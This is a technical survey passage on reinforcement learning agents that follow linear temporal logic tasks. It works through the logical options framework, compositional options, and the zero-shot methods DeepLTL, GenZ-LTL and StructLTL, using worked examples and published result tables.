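The first part describes what the agent must achieve, and it has to be co-safe so that an ordinary finite automaton can track it. The second part describes what must never happen. In the LOF experiments, it contained only simple bans such as G ¬lake.

The running example is a set of instructions for a driver, who should buy groceries, collect the child and go home. If the driver's partner calls and offers to collect the child, the driver should skip that step. The driver must never go into a lake. These instructions contain three kinds of proposition:

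| Kind | Example | Part of the formula | Use in LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| subgoal | at the grocery shop | task | true in exactly one state, with its own option |
| safety proposition | in a lake | safety | adds a cost wherever it is true |
| event proposition | the partner has called | task | changes the task, but the agent cannot control it |

The task automaton reads only subgoals and events. LOF turns the safety part into a penalty added to the ordinary reward. In Araki and colleagues' delivery grid, every step gave a reward of −1, and a step onto an obstacle gave a further −1,000.

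A subgoal can also appear in a prohibition, as the book does in G(book → G ¬water). LOF must then replace the subgoal in the safety part with a "safety twin", a second proposition that is true in the same state.

### One option for each subgoal

The option for subgoal p may start in any state and stops when p becomes true. Its policy maximizes the return in the environment, including safety penalties, over episodes that end at p. Training does not use the task automaton, so the same options remain usable when the task changes.

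The planner needs each option's reward model and transition model. The reward model R(s, o) is the value function of the option's policy, which many learning algorithms produce anyway.

The transition model is simple because p is true in only one state, sₚ. If the option takes k steps, then

P(sₚ | s, o) = E[γᵏ], and P(s′ | s, o) = 0 for every other s′.

Araki and colleagues set γ = 1 in their experiments, so the option reaches sₚ with weight 1 and there is no transition model to learn.

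The planner also needs the reward model only at the places where an option can begin. With one starting state and four subgoals, there are five such places and four options, so the planner needs 20 numbers, however large the environment is.

### Value iteration on pairs

LOF plans on the pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of the product process. In round k, it calculates

Qₖ(⟨s, q⟩, o) ← w(q) · R(s, o) + Σ T(q′ | q, L(s′), e) · Pr(e) · P(s′ | s, o) · Vₖ₋₁(⟨s′, q′⟩)

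Vₖ(⟨s, q⟩) ← maxₒ Qₖ(⟨s, q⟩, o).

The sum runs over all next automaton states q′, all combinations of events e, and all states s′ where the option could stop.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w(q) | a positive weight for the automaton state, always 1 in the experiments |
| R(s, o) | the expected return while the option runs |
| P(s′ \| s, o) | the discounted probability that the option stops in s′ |
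| Pr(e) | the probability of this combination of events |
| T(q′ \| q, L(s′), e) | 1 if the label of s′ and the events e take the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise |
| Vₖ₋₁(⟨s′, q′⟩) | the previous round's value for the rest of the task |

An ordinary SMDP update has only R, P and V. This one adds T to account for the task's progress and Pr(e) to account for outside events. If the driver knows from the start whether the partner will call, one combination of events has probability 1. The optimality proof assumes such knowledge. Without it, according to Araki and colleagues, LOF can still guarantee that the agent completes the task, but not that it does so optimally.

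When there are no events, γ = 1 and w(q) = 1, the first line reduces to

Q(⟨s, q⟩, o) = R(s, o) + V(⟨sₚ, q′⟩),

where q′ is the automaton state after the agent reaches sₚ. The value of an option is the return on the way to its subgoal plus the best return from there. After the last round, the meta-policy picks the option with the highest value in each pair.

### The child or the groceries

In a shorter errand, the driver must collect either the child or the groceries and then go home:

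F((child ∨ groceries) ∧ F home).

Suppose the trips have these costs:

| From | To | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start | child | 2 |
| start | groceries | 4 |
| child | home | 9 |
| groceries | home | 3 |

A greedy planner minimizes the penalty for the next change in the automaton's state. It collects the child for a penalty of 2, then incurs 9 more getting home, for a total of 11.

Value iteration starts with all values at 0, and each round uses the values from the previous round. The next table shows only options that advance the automaton, since the others do not affect the final values.

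| Round | At the child, one item collected | At the shop, one item collected | From the start: child option | From the start: groceries option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −3 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −4 + 0 = −4 |
| 2 | −9 | −3 | −2 − 9 = −11 | −4 − 3 = **−7** |
| 3 | −9 | −3 | −11 | −7 |

After one round, the child still looks like the better choice because the value of the trip home has not reached the start. It reaches the start in the second round, and the planner switches to the groceries, for a total cost of 7. The greedy choice is wrong whenever the trip from the child to home costs more than 5, and its loss grows without limit as that cost rises. LTL-Transfer can make the same mistake because it chooses the option most likely to complete the next edge.

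Suppose the task changes to "go home or collect the child, then buy groceries". If the four roads in the table are the only ones and run both ways, the trip from the child to the groceries costs 6 and the trip from the start to home costs 7. Going to the child first costs 2 + 6 = 8, and going home first costs 7 + 3 = 10. The reward models already contain these numbers, so the planner only has to repeat value iteration with the new automaton.

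### Testing the conditions of the theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Araki and colleagues states that LOF's meta-policy satisfies the task and earns the same expected return as the best policy over primitive actions on the product process. Its three main conditions follow. The condition on rewards and episode endings comes from the paper, and Araki and colleagues also list the other two in their conference slides.

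- Each subgoal is true in exactly one state, and its option can reach that state from anywhere.
- All step rewards are negative and bounded, and an episode ends only at its goal.
- From every automaton state, the agent can reach the accepting state through subgoals alone.

The theorem is easiest to understand when movement is deterministic. Any successful run visits the subgoals in some order. Replacing each stretch between two subgoals with the corresponding option cannot raise the cost, because that option already takes the lowest-cost route between the two states. Value iteration then finds the order with the lowest total cost.

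**One state per subgoal.** The earlier example with two copies of the book breaks this condition. The planner chooses between options, not between the places where one option might stop, so it cannot compare the two copies. Giving each copy its own proposition and option fixes this, but the same fix is not possible for a region in continuous space, which contains infinitely many points.

If waiting had zero reward, an option could wait forever without lowering its return. Araki and colleagues argue that with negative rewards, an agent that never reaches its goal has a return of minus infinity, so reaching the goal is always better. This holds only when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, wandering forever gives a return of only −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the only bridge to the subgoal carried a penalty of 1,000 and lay a few steps away, the best discounted policy would never cross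 it.

The condition that an accepting state be reachable from every automaton state rules out tasks that an agent can ruin by visiting subgoals in the wrong order. In ¬desk U book, for example, visiting the desk before the book takes the automaton to "failed", and no subgoal leads out of that state. Araki and colleagues make the same assumption in their appendix, although the lemma they derive from it guarantees success only from automaton states that are not traps. Even if the condition covered only those states, a book option trained without the task automaton might still pass through the desk.

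Passing through another subgoal can break the theorem even when nothing can ruin the task. Suppose the driver must collect the child, and must also visit the bank if the car passes the shop first:

F child ∧ ((¬shop U child) ∨ F bank).

The direct road to the child takes 2 steps and passes the shop. A detour that avoids the shop takes 4 steps, and the bank is 10 steps from the child. LOF's update uses only the label where an option stops, so it values the child option at −2, as if the task ended there. The real automaton also reads the shop's label on the way, so the driver has to continue to the bank, for a total of 12 steps. The best policy over primitive actions takes the detour and finishes in 4 steps. All the theorem's listed conditions hold in this example, so the theorem also needs to assume that options do not change the automaton's state along the way. The tasks in the LOF experiments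 do not expose this gap.

Random movement exposes another one. Suppose an agent can buy milk at either end of a street that is seven steps long. It enters the street through a revolving door, which takes one step and lets it out next to one shop or the other with equal probability. A policy over primitive actions sees where it has come out and walks one step to the nearer shop, for a total of 2. LOF has to choose a shop before the door, so its expected cost is

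1 + (1 + 6)/2 = 4.5.

Liu and Jing measured this loss from commitment. The proof combines options that are optimal for their own subgoals with an optimal choice among them, but leaves out the benefit of changing subgoals partway. An agent that reselected its option at every step, using values on the product process, would turn to the nearer shop.

### Does the theorem cover safety?

The theorem guarantees only the task part of the formula. Breaking a safety rule carries a finite penalty, while leaving the task unfinished carries an infinite one, so the best policy breaks a safety rule when there is no other way to finish. Araki and colleagues acknowledge this and say they put the task before safety.

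The penalty is enough to keep an optimal option from ever touching an obstacle if movement is deterministic and every subgoal has a safe route of fewer than 1,000 steps. With random movement, an optimal option may risk hitting an obstacle to save steps. For example, it takes a shortcut that saves 12 steps and has a 1% chance of hitting one obstacle, because the expected penalty is 10.

For users who put safety first, Araki and colleagues suggest ending the run at the first violation. This can backfire when no safe route exists. With γ = 1, the reward lost by wandering forever exceeds any finite penalty for a violation, so the best policy is to break the rule and end the run. Limiting the length of the run fixes this particular case, because 100 steps of wandering reduce the total reward by only 100, far less than the violation penalty of 1,000.

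The general version of LOF also handles safety rules that need memory. It builds a second automaton for the safety part and trains each option on pairs of environment state and safety state. The transition model must then predict the safety state in which the option will stop, and the planner must pass this state on to the next option. The options need retraining if a safety rule changes, but not if only the task changes.

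Optimal options are also easier to assume than to train, as LOF's failures on the obstacle tasks of Manganaris and colleagues suggest.

### Experiments with LOF

Araki and colleagues tested LOF in three simulated domains. In the first, a truck delivered packages to places a, b and c on a grid with obstacles and returned to its home, h. In the second, a two-link arm had to touch coloured balls. In the third, a robot arm packed food into a lunchbox. Only the grid had obstacles, so the other two domains did not test safety.

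The four tasks had the same structure in each domain. For the truck, they were:

- sequential: deliver a, then b, then c, and return home;
- IF: deliver c and then a, unless someone cancels a;
- OR: deliver a or b, then c;
- composite: deliver a or b, then c unless someone cancels it, and return home.

The researchers compared five methods, and measured cumulative reward as a stand-in for satisfaction of the formula.

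| Method | How it works | Result | Steps to adapt to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF with value iteration | plans over options and automaton states | best or nearly best return | about 10–50 |
| LOF with Q-learning | learns the meta-policy from samples | equally high return | about 50–250 |
| greedy | takes the cheapest next automaton edge | lower return on OR and composite | 0 |
| flat options | uses options but ignores the automaton | did not satisfy the tasks | not applicable |
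| reward machine | learns one policy per automaton state | slow to learn, highest final return on the two-link arm | not applicable |

The Q-learning variant takes longer to adapt, but it doesn't need to know the automaton's transitions in advance. The planning version adapts in 10 to 50 steps without new experience from the environment. Araki and colleagues report this figure only for their own benchmarks, where every new task used subgoals that already had options.

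The reward machine trained for up to 800,000 steps on the two-link arm, compared with 45,000 for the other methods. Part of this difference comes from the rewards, since LOF gave feedback at every subgoal and the reward machine gave a reward only for finishing the task. Araki and colleagues say that rewarding every automaton transition would probably have made the reward machine about as fast as LOF, and they do not claim that LOF is inherently more efficient. They add that such rewards could have led the reward machine to prefer a costly path with many transitions. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this problem and made the comparison fairer.

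The reward machine eventually earned more reward on the arm because the subgoals there were small spheres. The LOF options were trained to reach a subgoal regardless of what came next, so they could enter a sphere at a point or speed that made the next movement harder. The reward machine learned a policy for the whole remaining task and could swing the arm through one sphere on its way to another. According to the main text, the reward machine also did better in the lunchbox domain, but according to the appendix, it had not converged there after 10 million steps.

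The grid results are the most reliable, because Araki and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and method. They trained only one on the two-link arm and one in the lunchbox domain, where they evaluated it on two runs. The error bars for these two domains therefore do not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Combining options with "and" and "or"

In LOF, an "or" in the formula becomes a choice between options. *Compositional planning in Markov decision processes* (Liu and Fu, 2018) instead combines the options themselves. Given one option for region A and another for region B, it builds a new option for "A or B" without training from scratch.

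Their program first ranks each automaton state by the smallest number of transitions left to acceptance. An edge makes progress if it lowers the rank by one. For each region r on such an edge, the program creates a task

¬unsafe U r,

and computes an option that may start anywhere and stops in r or in an unsafe state. The option gets a reward for reaching r and nothing for an unsafe state. Safety is therefore part of the probability of success, whereas in LOF a violation has a price and the run continues.

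To combine formulas, Liu and Fu use a function with an adjustable parameter η. If xᵢ is the probability of satisfying formula i, then

λ = (1/η) · log Σᵢ exp(η xᵢ).

A large positive η makes λ close to the largest xᵢ, which corresponds to "or". A large negative η makes λ close to the smallest xᵢ, which corresponds to "and". For example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, λ is about 0.9 when η = 10 and about 0.2 when η = −10.

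The combined option chooses between the original options at random. It chooses option j with a probability proportional to

Σᵢ exp(η Qᵢ(s, oⱼ)),

where Qᵢ(s, oⱼ) is the probability that option j satisfies formula i. Suppose option A reaches region A with probability 0.9 and region B with probability 0.1, while option B reaches region B with probability 0.6 and region A with probability 0.1. With η = 10, the combined option for "A or B" chooses option A about 95% of the time.

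In practice, Liu and Fu discounted these values by 0.9 per step, so the combined option also favours nearby regions. On the errand, an option for "child or groceries" would tend to lead to the child first. The planner can still avoid the greedy mistake because it keeps the separate groceries option.

Combining options with "and" is harder. To visit both A and B, a robot has to remember which one it has already visited. Liu and Fu explain that without this memory, it may go back and forth between them forever. Their combined option therefore only approximates the task of reaching a place where A and B overlap. When the regions are separate, the task automaton provides the memory.

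When η is negative, the formula for choosing options can also favor the option with the lower λ. Suppose one option satisfies each of two temporal logic formulas with probability 0.8, and another satisfies each with probability 0.1. With η = −10, the formula for choosing options picks the second option over 99% of the time. In the test, however, the combined option for "and" came within about 0.1% of the value that Liu and Fu computed directly, so their program may not have used the formula as printed.

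The planning tests used a 6 × 8 grid where a move succeeded with probability 0.7. Three tasks shared the same three basic options. Task 1 was to visit region 1 and then regions 2 and 3, task 2 was to visit region 1 or 3 and then region 2, and task 3 was to end in the overlap of regions 2 and 3. All three also required the robot to avoid unsafe cells.

| Planner | Probability of success, tasks 1 / 2 / 3 | Rounds of value iteration | Seconds |
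|---|---|---|---|
| primitive actions, ordinary maximum | 0.54 / 0.88 / 0.89 | 46 / 24 / 24 | 0.6 / 0.28 / 0.22 |
| primitive actions, softmax | 0.35 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 45 / 25 / 23 | 0.6 / 0.32 / 0.21 |
| options only, softmax | 0.47 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 0.1 / 0.03 / 0.02 |
| both, softmax | 0.41 / 0.88 / 0.87 | 34 / 18 / 15 | 0.4 / 0.17 / 0.12 |

The softmax planners replace the maximum in value iteration with a smooth version that also rewards randomness. This explains why adding primitive actions to the options lowered the result on task 1 from 0.47 to 0.41. With an ordinary maximum, extra choices could not have lowered the best value.

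Planning with options alone was much faster, but computing the three basic options took another 0.5 seconds. For task 1, the total was 0.6 seconds, the same as for ordinary planning. Over all three tasks, the total was about 0.65 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for ordinary planning. Most of the saving therefore came from reusing the options.

### Planning with the options' value functions

LOF and the method of Liu and Fu both need a labelling function, which is difficult to write when a robot sees its surroundings only through sensors. He and colleagues replace the labels with the value functions of their four navigation skills, one for each zone colour. The planner describes any situation by four numbers,

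Z(s) = [V₁(s), V₂(s), V₃(s), V₄(s)],

which estimate the robot's chance of reaching each colour. The description has the same length whether the robot's sensors produce ten readings or ten thousand.

The task is a formula in signal temporal logic. In the formula, the robot is at a red zone if Z(s) is within 0.1 of the values recorded at a red zone. He and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 examples to predict how Z changes when the robot runs a skill for 100 steps.

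The planner looks for a sequence of skills whose predicted path has the highest robustness. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten skills, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences at random and spends more time on those that begin well. In the demonstrations, the robot replanned after every two skills. The method uses no task automaton because the planner evaluates the formula on the whole predicted path.

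He and colleagues tested 100 random formulas of each of three types. In the predicted paths, at least 75% of each type succeeded. When they measured actual distances in the simulator, at least 75% still succeeded for tasks that required reaching some zones while avoiding others, and for tasks that required staying in a zone. Results were worse for tasks that required visiting zones in a fixed order. The planner sometimes moved on before the robot had reached the current zone, and some skills failed to bring the robot to the right place.

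The prediction covers only the end of each 100-step run, so the planner misses a violation if the robot crosses a forbidden zone and leaves it before the run ends. Shorter runs would reveal more of the path but require longer plans. LOF can include such a violation in an option's reward model, because that model adds up the penalties from every step.

### Developments since LOF

More recent methods often train a single policy that takes the subgoal as an input, instead of a separate option for each subgoal. ACQL does this for a fixed task. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) extends the approach to formulas unseen in training, including those for tasks that never end. It uses the Büchi automaton and a learned value function to choose the next subgoal.

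*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) objects that a policy focused on one subgoal at a time can miss the best overall solution. Value iteration in LOF avoids one form of this problem by comparing complete sequences of subgoals. But each LOF option still doesn't account for what comes after its own subgoal, which is why the reward machine overtook LOF on the two-link arm. Future-dependent options address this by giving each option's policy information about later subgoals.

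Research not specific to LTL has also made progress on subgoals that cover more than one state. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) divides an environment into regions and uses options that run until the agent leaves its current region. The number of steps needed to cross a region depends on where the agent entered. Suppose a park has a west gate 2 steps from the road home and an east gate 9 steps from it. No single distance from the park to the road is right for both gates, but the planner can use 2 or 9 if it knows which region the agent was in before.

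Their planner therefore makes each transition depend on the previous region as well as the current one. Cipollone and colleagues prove that if options can achieve every transition in the high-level model with about the probability and in about the time the model specifies, a plan on that model translates into a nearly optimal policy in the environment. Their learning algorithm, RARL, trains these options and corrects overly optimistic rewards in the model. It cannot change the division into regions, so someone has to supply a suitable one.

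## Carrying out formulas not seen in training

A planner can run separately trained options in a new order, but it cannot change how each one reaches its subgoal. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 12 cells has to deliver a book, and two copies are available.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | | start | | | | | book | | | desk | water |

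The task is F(book ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬water, and the episode ends at delivery. An option trained only to reach a book goes to the nearer copy, as in the earlier example with two copies. From cell 3 it goes left, which takes 2 moves to the book and 10 to the desk, 12 in total. Going right takes 5 + 3 = 8. If the battery lasts ten moves, the book option makes delivery impossible.

If the robot had to take the book to a shelf in cell 2 instead, going left would take three moves and going right would take 11. Therefore, no single policy for "book" is best for both tasks. A separate option for each copy would help in this corridor, but not in a building where the books are in new places every day. LPOPL solves the problem by learning a policy for each remaining formula, but only for formulas that arise from its training tasks.

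The alternative is a single policy π(a | s, task), a neural network that takes the task, or part of it, as an input. After training on many tasks, it can attempt new ones without further training (zero-shot execution). Options are then only implicit. While the automaton stays in one state, the network usually receives the same task input and acts like the policy of one option. When the automaton changes state, the input changes and the next implicit option begins from wherever the robot is.

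The most direct approach is to give the network the formula itself. LTL2Action feeds the formula's syntax tree to a graph neural network and uses progression to remove the parts that the agent has completed. The network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. In the methods below, a program works out the subgoals first, so the network only has to learn how to reach them.

### Options that depend on later subgoals

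*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* keeps one option for each proposition but gives each option's policy a list ξ of the subgoals that follow. The option for p may start anywhere and stops when p becomes true. In the corridor, the robot would run the book option with ξ = [desk].

A second network, V(s; ξ), estimates the return from completing the list ξ from state s. When an action leads to s′ with reward r, the training target for its value is

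r + γ V(s′; ξ) if p is true in s′,

r + γ maxₐ′ Q_p(s′, a′; ξ) otherwise.

The first line passes information about the desk back to the book option. With γ = 1 and a reward of −1 per move, V is −10 in cell 1 and −3 in cell 8. From cell 3, going left to cell 1 is worth −2 − 10 = −12, and going right to cell 8 is worth −5 − 3 = −8.

The network V learns from longer stretches of experience. Its target is the reward collected up to the next subgoal plus either the network's own estimate for the rest of the list or the return the agent earned in that episode, whichever is larger. Taking the larger value speeds up early learning, when all the estimates are small. On a slippery map, it also makes the estimates too high, because lucky runs raise the target with no offsetting drop from unlucky ones.

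The agent trains on random lists that grow from one subgoal to five. The program generates several lists at a time and picks the one with the lowest predicted value, so that the agent practises on harder lists. The agent also learns from failed runs through hindsight replay.

For a new formula, the program lists every sequence of propositions that would complete it. For example, the sequences for F(a ∧ F((b ∨ c) ∧ F(d ∨ e))) are a-b-d, a-b-e, a-c-d and a-c-e. The agent follows the sequence with the highest V and chooses again after each subgoal.

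To avoid violations, the program finds the propositions that would currently make the formula false. It rejects an action and samples another if the value of trying to make one of these propositions true exceeds a threshold. For a proposition such as being in the water, this value measures how easily the robot could get there if it tried. Close to the water, the program may reject every action, including those that lead away, and the algorithm as printed would then keep sampling forever.

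The researchers tested the method in three environments with random layouts: a grid of letters, a grid of four rooms with locked corridors, and a simulated robot among coloured circles. Some test formulas offered a choice of three to six subgoal sequences, and others combined ordering rules such as ¬a U (b ∧ F(¬c U d)). In the four-room grid, an option for reaching a letter behind a lock learned to fetch the matching key first, although there were no propositions for keys.

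The results are average returns, which do not show how many runs violated the formula. Independent options learned quickly at first but ended with the lowest return. This is good evidence that looking ahead helps, because the future-dependent options used the same training method and hindsight replay. The future-dependent options also learned faster than two networks that read the whole formula, but hindsight replay may explain much of that lead. Those networks could not use it, and removing it hurt the future-dependent options more than removing V did.

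### Sequences to reach and avoid

A list of single propositions cannot express a subgoal such as "red and magenta at once", and a finite list cannot describe a task that never ends. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, remove both limits and also give the policy the prohibitions. Their program starts from the current state of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and finds every path to a cycle that contains an accepting state. For each step from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ on a path, it collects two sets of labels:

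- Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that take the automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁;
- Aᵢ⁻ contains the labels that take it from qᵢ to any other state, apart from qᵢ itself.

In the corridor, the policy receives "reach {book}, avoid {water}; then reach {desk}, avoid {water}". For a task that never ends, the program repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. One part of the network encodes each set of labels as the sum of the labels' learned vectors. A recurrent network then processes the steps from last to first, so the most urgent step comes last.

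The agent trains on a random sequence in each episode, so training needs no formulas. It earns 1 for completing all the steps. If it meets a label that it should currently avoid, it earns −1 and the episode ends. The sequences get longer as the agent improves.

Given a new formula, the agent follows the available sequence σ with the highest learned value V(s, σ) until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

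The avoid set Aᵢ⁻ can also contain harmless labels. On the task F axe ∧ F wood, a path that starts with the axe has {wood} in its avoid set, although collecting wood early would help. At test time, the program therefore keeps only labels that would lower the predicted value by at least a threshold, which was 0.4 in the experiments.

Because violations lower V, the agent takes danger into account when it chooses a sequence. Jackermeier and Abate tested this with the task

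(¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta,

on a layout where yellow was safer to reach than green. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs and LTL2Action in 50.2%. GCRL-LTL, which trains a policy to reach each proposition and searches the automaton for a route, succeeded in 9.2%. It ignores prohibitions when it chooses the route, so it headed for green.

The main tests used three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot senses coloured zones by lidar, which measures distances in many directions. In FlatWorld, coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. The table gives the range of success rates across the test formulas.

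| Environment | Formulas | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 97–100% | 82–100% | 41–79% |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 90–98% | 85–89% | 14–93% |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 86–100% | 0–82% | 7–100% |

DeepLTL was also faster in ZoneEnv. On F(green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)) ∧ F magenta, its successful runs took 303 steps on average, compared with 424 for LTL2Action and 452 for GCRL-LTL. Jackermeier and Abate do not report how many of the failed runs broke a prohibition and how many ran out of time.

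A task with a large automaton is not necessarily difficult. On one LetterWorld formula whose automaton had 656 states, DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs. On the much shorter formula ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), it succeeded in only 82%, because the agent has little room to move when it must avoid five letters.

### One subgoal at a time

A policy trained on short sequences may behave badly when a new formula produces a long one. *One Subgoal at a Time* avoids this by giving the policy only the current step, as one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. A long task then consists of inputs familiar from training. The drawback is that in the corridor, the paper's method, GenZ-LTL, receives only "reach {book}, avoid {water}", so it would go left and need 12 moves.

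GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint instead of a penalty. Each state has a score h, which is 1 if its label is in the avoid set and −1 otherwise. One network learns V_r, the expected reward for reaching the subgoal. Another learns V_h, the worst score that will occur from now on. Training maximizes V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0, wherever that is possible. A third network sets a multiplier λ(s), which acts as the price of a violation in state s and rises where the policy keeps breaking the constraint. When several subgoals are available, the agent chooses the one with the highest

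V_r − λ V_h.

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning also learns the worst future score, but for a fixed task.

The second change simplifies what the policy observes. The lidar in ZoneEnv gives a separate set of distances for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy only two sets, the distances to the target colour and the distance along each beam to the nearest forbidden colour. These inputs don't identify the colours, so the policy can handle new ones. This simplification requires that every proposition have comparable sensor readings and that there be a sensible way to merge the readings for propositions the agent should avoid.

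The agent switches subgoal when the automaton changes state or when a time limit expires. The researchers base the limit on the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training. In one test, the formula was

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta),

but the blue and green zones did not overlap. They were closer than magenta, so the agent usually tried them first. GenZ-LTL gave up after the time limit and went to magenta, while the baselines got stuck. If no alternative is left, it reports failure, even though a different choice earlier might have worked.

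The next table gives average success and violation rates, in that order. The RAD-embeddings method gives its policy an encoding of a whole finite automaton.

| Test formulas | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, four from DeepLTL | 98% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 4% | 87% / 3% | 62% / 7% |
| LetterWorld, four more complex | 95% / 0% | 76% / 1% | 82% / 7% | 65% / 11% | 24% / 20% |
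| ZoneEnv, four from DeepLTL | 99% / 1% | 91% / 4% | 94% / 4% | 88% / 5% | 57% / 17% |
| ZoneEnv, four more complex | 98% / 1% | 87% / 3% | 70% / 0% | 70% / 9% | 12% / 17% |

The low violation rate of RAD-embeddings on the last row is less impressive than it looks, because 30% of its runs achieved nothing within the time allowed. The largest difference in safety from DeepLTL came on

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F(green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))),

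where DeepLTL violated the formula in 12% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 1%.

The first row probably understates what DeepLTL can do. On the same four formulas, Jackermeier and Abate reported success rates of 97% to 100%, compared with an average of 87% in the new comparison. They describe an agent that samples its actions from the policy's distribution, while the new comparison made every policy deterministic. A deterministic policy can repeat the same loop until time runs out, which may explain part of the difference. On the four shared ZoneEnv formulas, the two papers' figures for DeepLTL agree to within about two percentage points.

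The constraint made the most difference on tasks that never end. The researchers ran each episode ten times as long as in training. On G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta), GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL.

### Guards as inputs

DeepLTL's sets of labels become unwieldy when many propositions can be true together, because each new proposition can double the number of labels. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* replaces the sets with short Boolean formulas called guards. Suppose the propositions are a, b, c and d, and an automaton edge accepts the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The guard a ∧ ¬c describes exactly these labels. The method finds such guards with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool from circuit design, and must be given the labels that can occur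 in the environment.

The StructLTL method gives the policy two guards for each step, one for the labels to reach and one for the labels to avoid. The network has a learned vector for each proposition and modifies it if the proposition is negated. It first combines the vectors of propositions joined by "and", then combines the results joined by "or". An agent that has learned "carrying a crate" and "in region B" separately therefore has a good chance of handling both together.

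An attention mechanism then adds information from later steps to the vector for the current step, giving less weight to steps further ahead. In the corridor, the desk could therefore influence which book the robot fetches. Training resembles DeepLTL's, with random sequences of at most two steps. The agent again chooses a sequence by its learned value and reconsiders the choice when the automaton changes state.

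The researchers changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple zone. For a task such as F((purple ∨ blue) ∧ F green), an agent that plans only for the first subgoal may enter purple and make the second impossible. They also built a warehouse in which a robot carries crates and vases between regions. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations do not work in the warehouse, so the researchers tested a version without them in both environments. The table averages the reported success rates over the formulas in each group.

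| Test formulas | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | GenZ-LTL, full observations | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv with trap, five ordinary tasks | 96% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 59% |
| ZoneEnv with trap, three tasks that need planning ahead | 93% | 85% | 55% | 54% | 33% |
| Warehouse, ten tasks | 93% | 77% | not applicable | 75% | 41% |

In one warehouse task, the robot had to pick up a crate and was not allowed to put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, DeepLTL in 67% and GenZ-LTL in 6%. On another warehouse task, GenZ-LTL did better than StructLTL, succeeding in 93% of runs compared with 80%.

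The guards helped most with new combinations of propositions. After training on conjunctions of at most two propositions, the agents attempted six tasks with conjunctions of three. StructLTL's success rates ranged from 77% to 97%, GenZ-LTL's from 45% to 77% and DeepLTL's from 4% to 78%. StructLTL also generally had lower violation rates than the baselines during training.

### Whether to look ahead

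*One Subgoal at a Time* concedes that its method is myopic, but argues that the hard part of following new formulas is the many combinations of propositions, not the structure of the formula. The results with the purple zones show that this argument fails when the way an agent reaches one subgoal can rule out the next. In that case, seeing only the current subgoal is not enough, and the time limit takes effect too late to help.

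How much looking ahead helps depends on the environment and on how efficiently the policy moves. The researchers designed the purple zones to penalize agents that do not look ahead. On the five ordinary tasks in the same environment, GenZ-LTL matched StructLTL. Its successful runs were shorter on all eight ZoneEnv tasks, taking 179 steps rather than 222 on the first, for example.

On the four formulas taken from DeepLTL's ZoneEnv tests, DeepLTL took fewer steps than GenZ-LTL, averaging 220 in successful runs against 255. On the more complex formulas, GenZ-LTL took fewer, with 409 against DeepLTL's 505. This fits the argument that DeepLTL plans well on sequences like those it trained on and less well on longer ones.

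But a policy that looks ahead can still succeed on long sequences. In LetterWorld, Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL on sequences of at most three steps, and it succeeded in 98% of runs on tasks that required reaching 12 letters in order. On six-step tasks with a letter to avoid at each step, it succeeded in 95%, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action. StructLTL also kept high success rates on sequences of up to 12 subgoals after training on sequences of two.

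GenZ-LTL gives its policy one subgoal at a time, but it also differs from DeepLTL in its constraint and its observations. With full observations, its average success rate on the five ordinary tasks was 91%, about the same as DeepLTL's 92%, so much of its higher success rate seems to come from the simplified observations. The constraint appears to account for part of its better safety, since a version with full observations still improved on DeepLTL when the researchers placed a forbidden zone directly in the robot's way. The two approaches could be combined by giving a policy the whole sequence of subgoals and training it under this constraint.

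### Options from diffusion models

A diffusion model can also generate an option's movements. It learns from recorded trajectories to turn random noise into a plausible new trajectory through many small corrections. For a new formula, a program can sample a batch of short trajectories from the model, work out their labels, and run one that advances the automaton without a forbidden label. The formula affects only this selection, so the model needs no retraining. However, the robot may not exactly follow the predicted path that the program checked, and the model can generate only movements similar to those in its data.

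### What a learned match cannot guarantee

If the labels are correct, the automaton still recognises success on a task that ends, whatever policy produced the run. The learned methods lose the guarantees about what happens before success.

LTL-Transfer can rule out violations by comparing guards when movement is deterministic, but there is no such proof for a neural network. GenZ-LTL's violation rate of about 1% was measured on random layouts and may not hold on others.

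Its constraint has the same weakness as ACQL's. When movement is random, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have up to a 50% chance of a violation.

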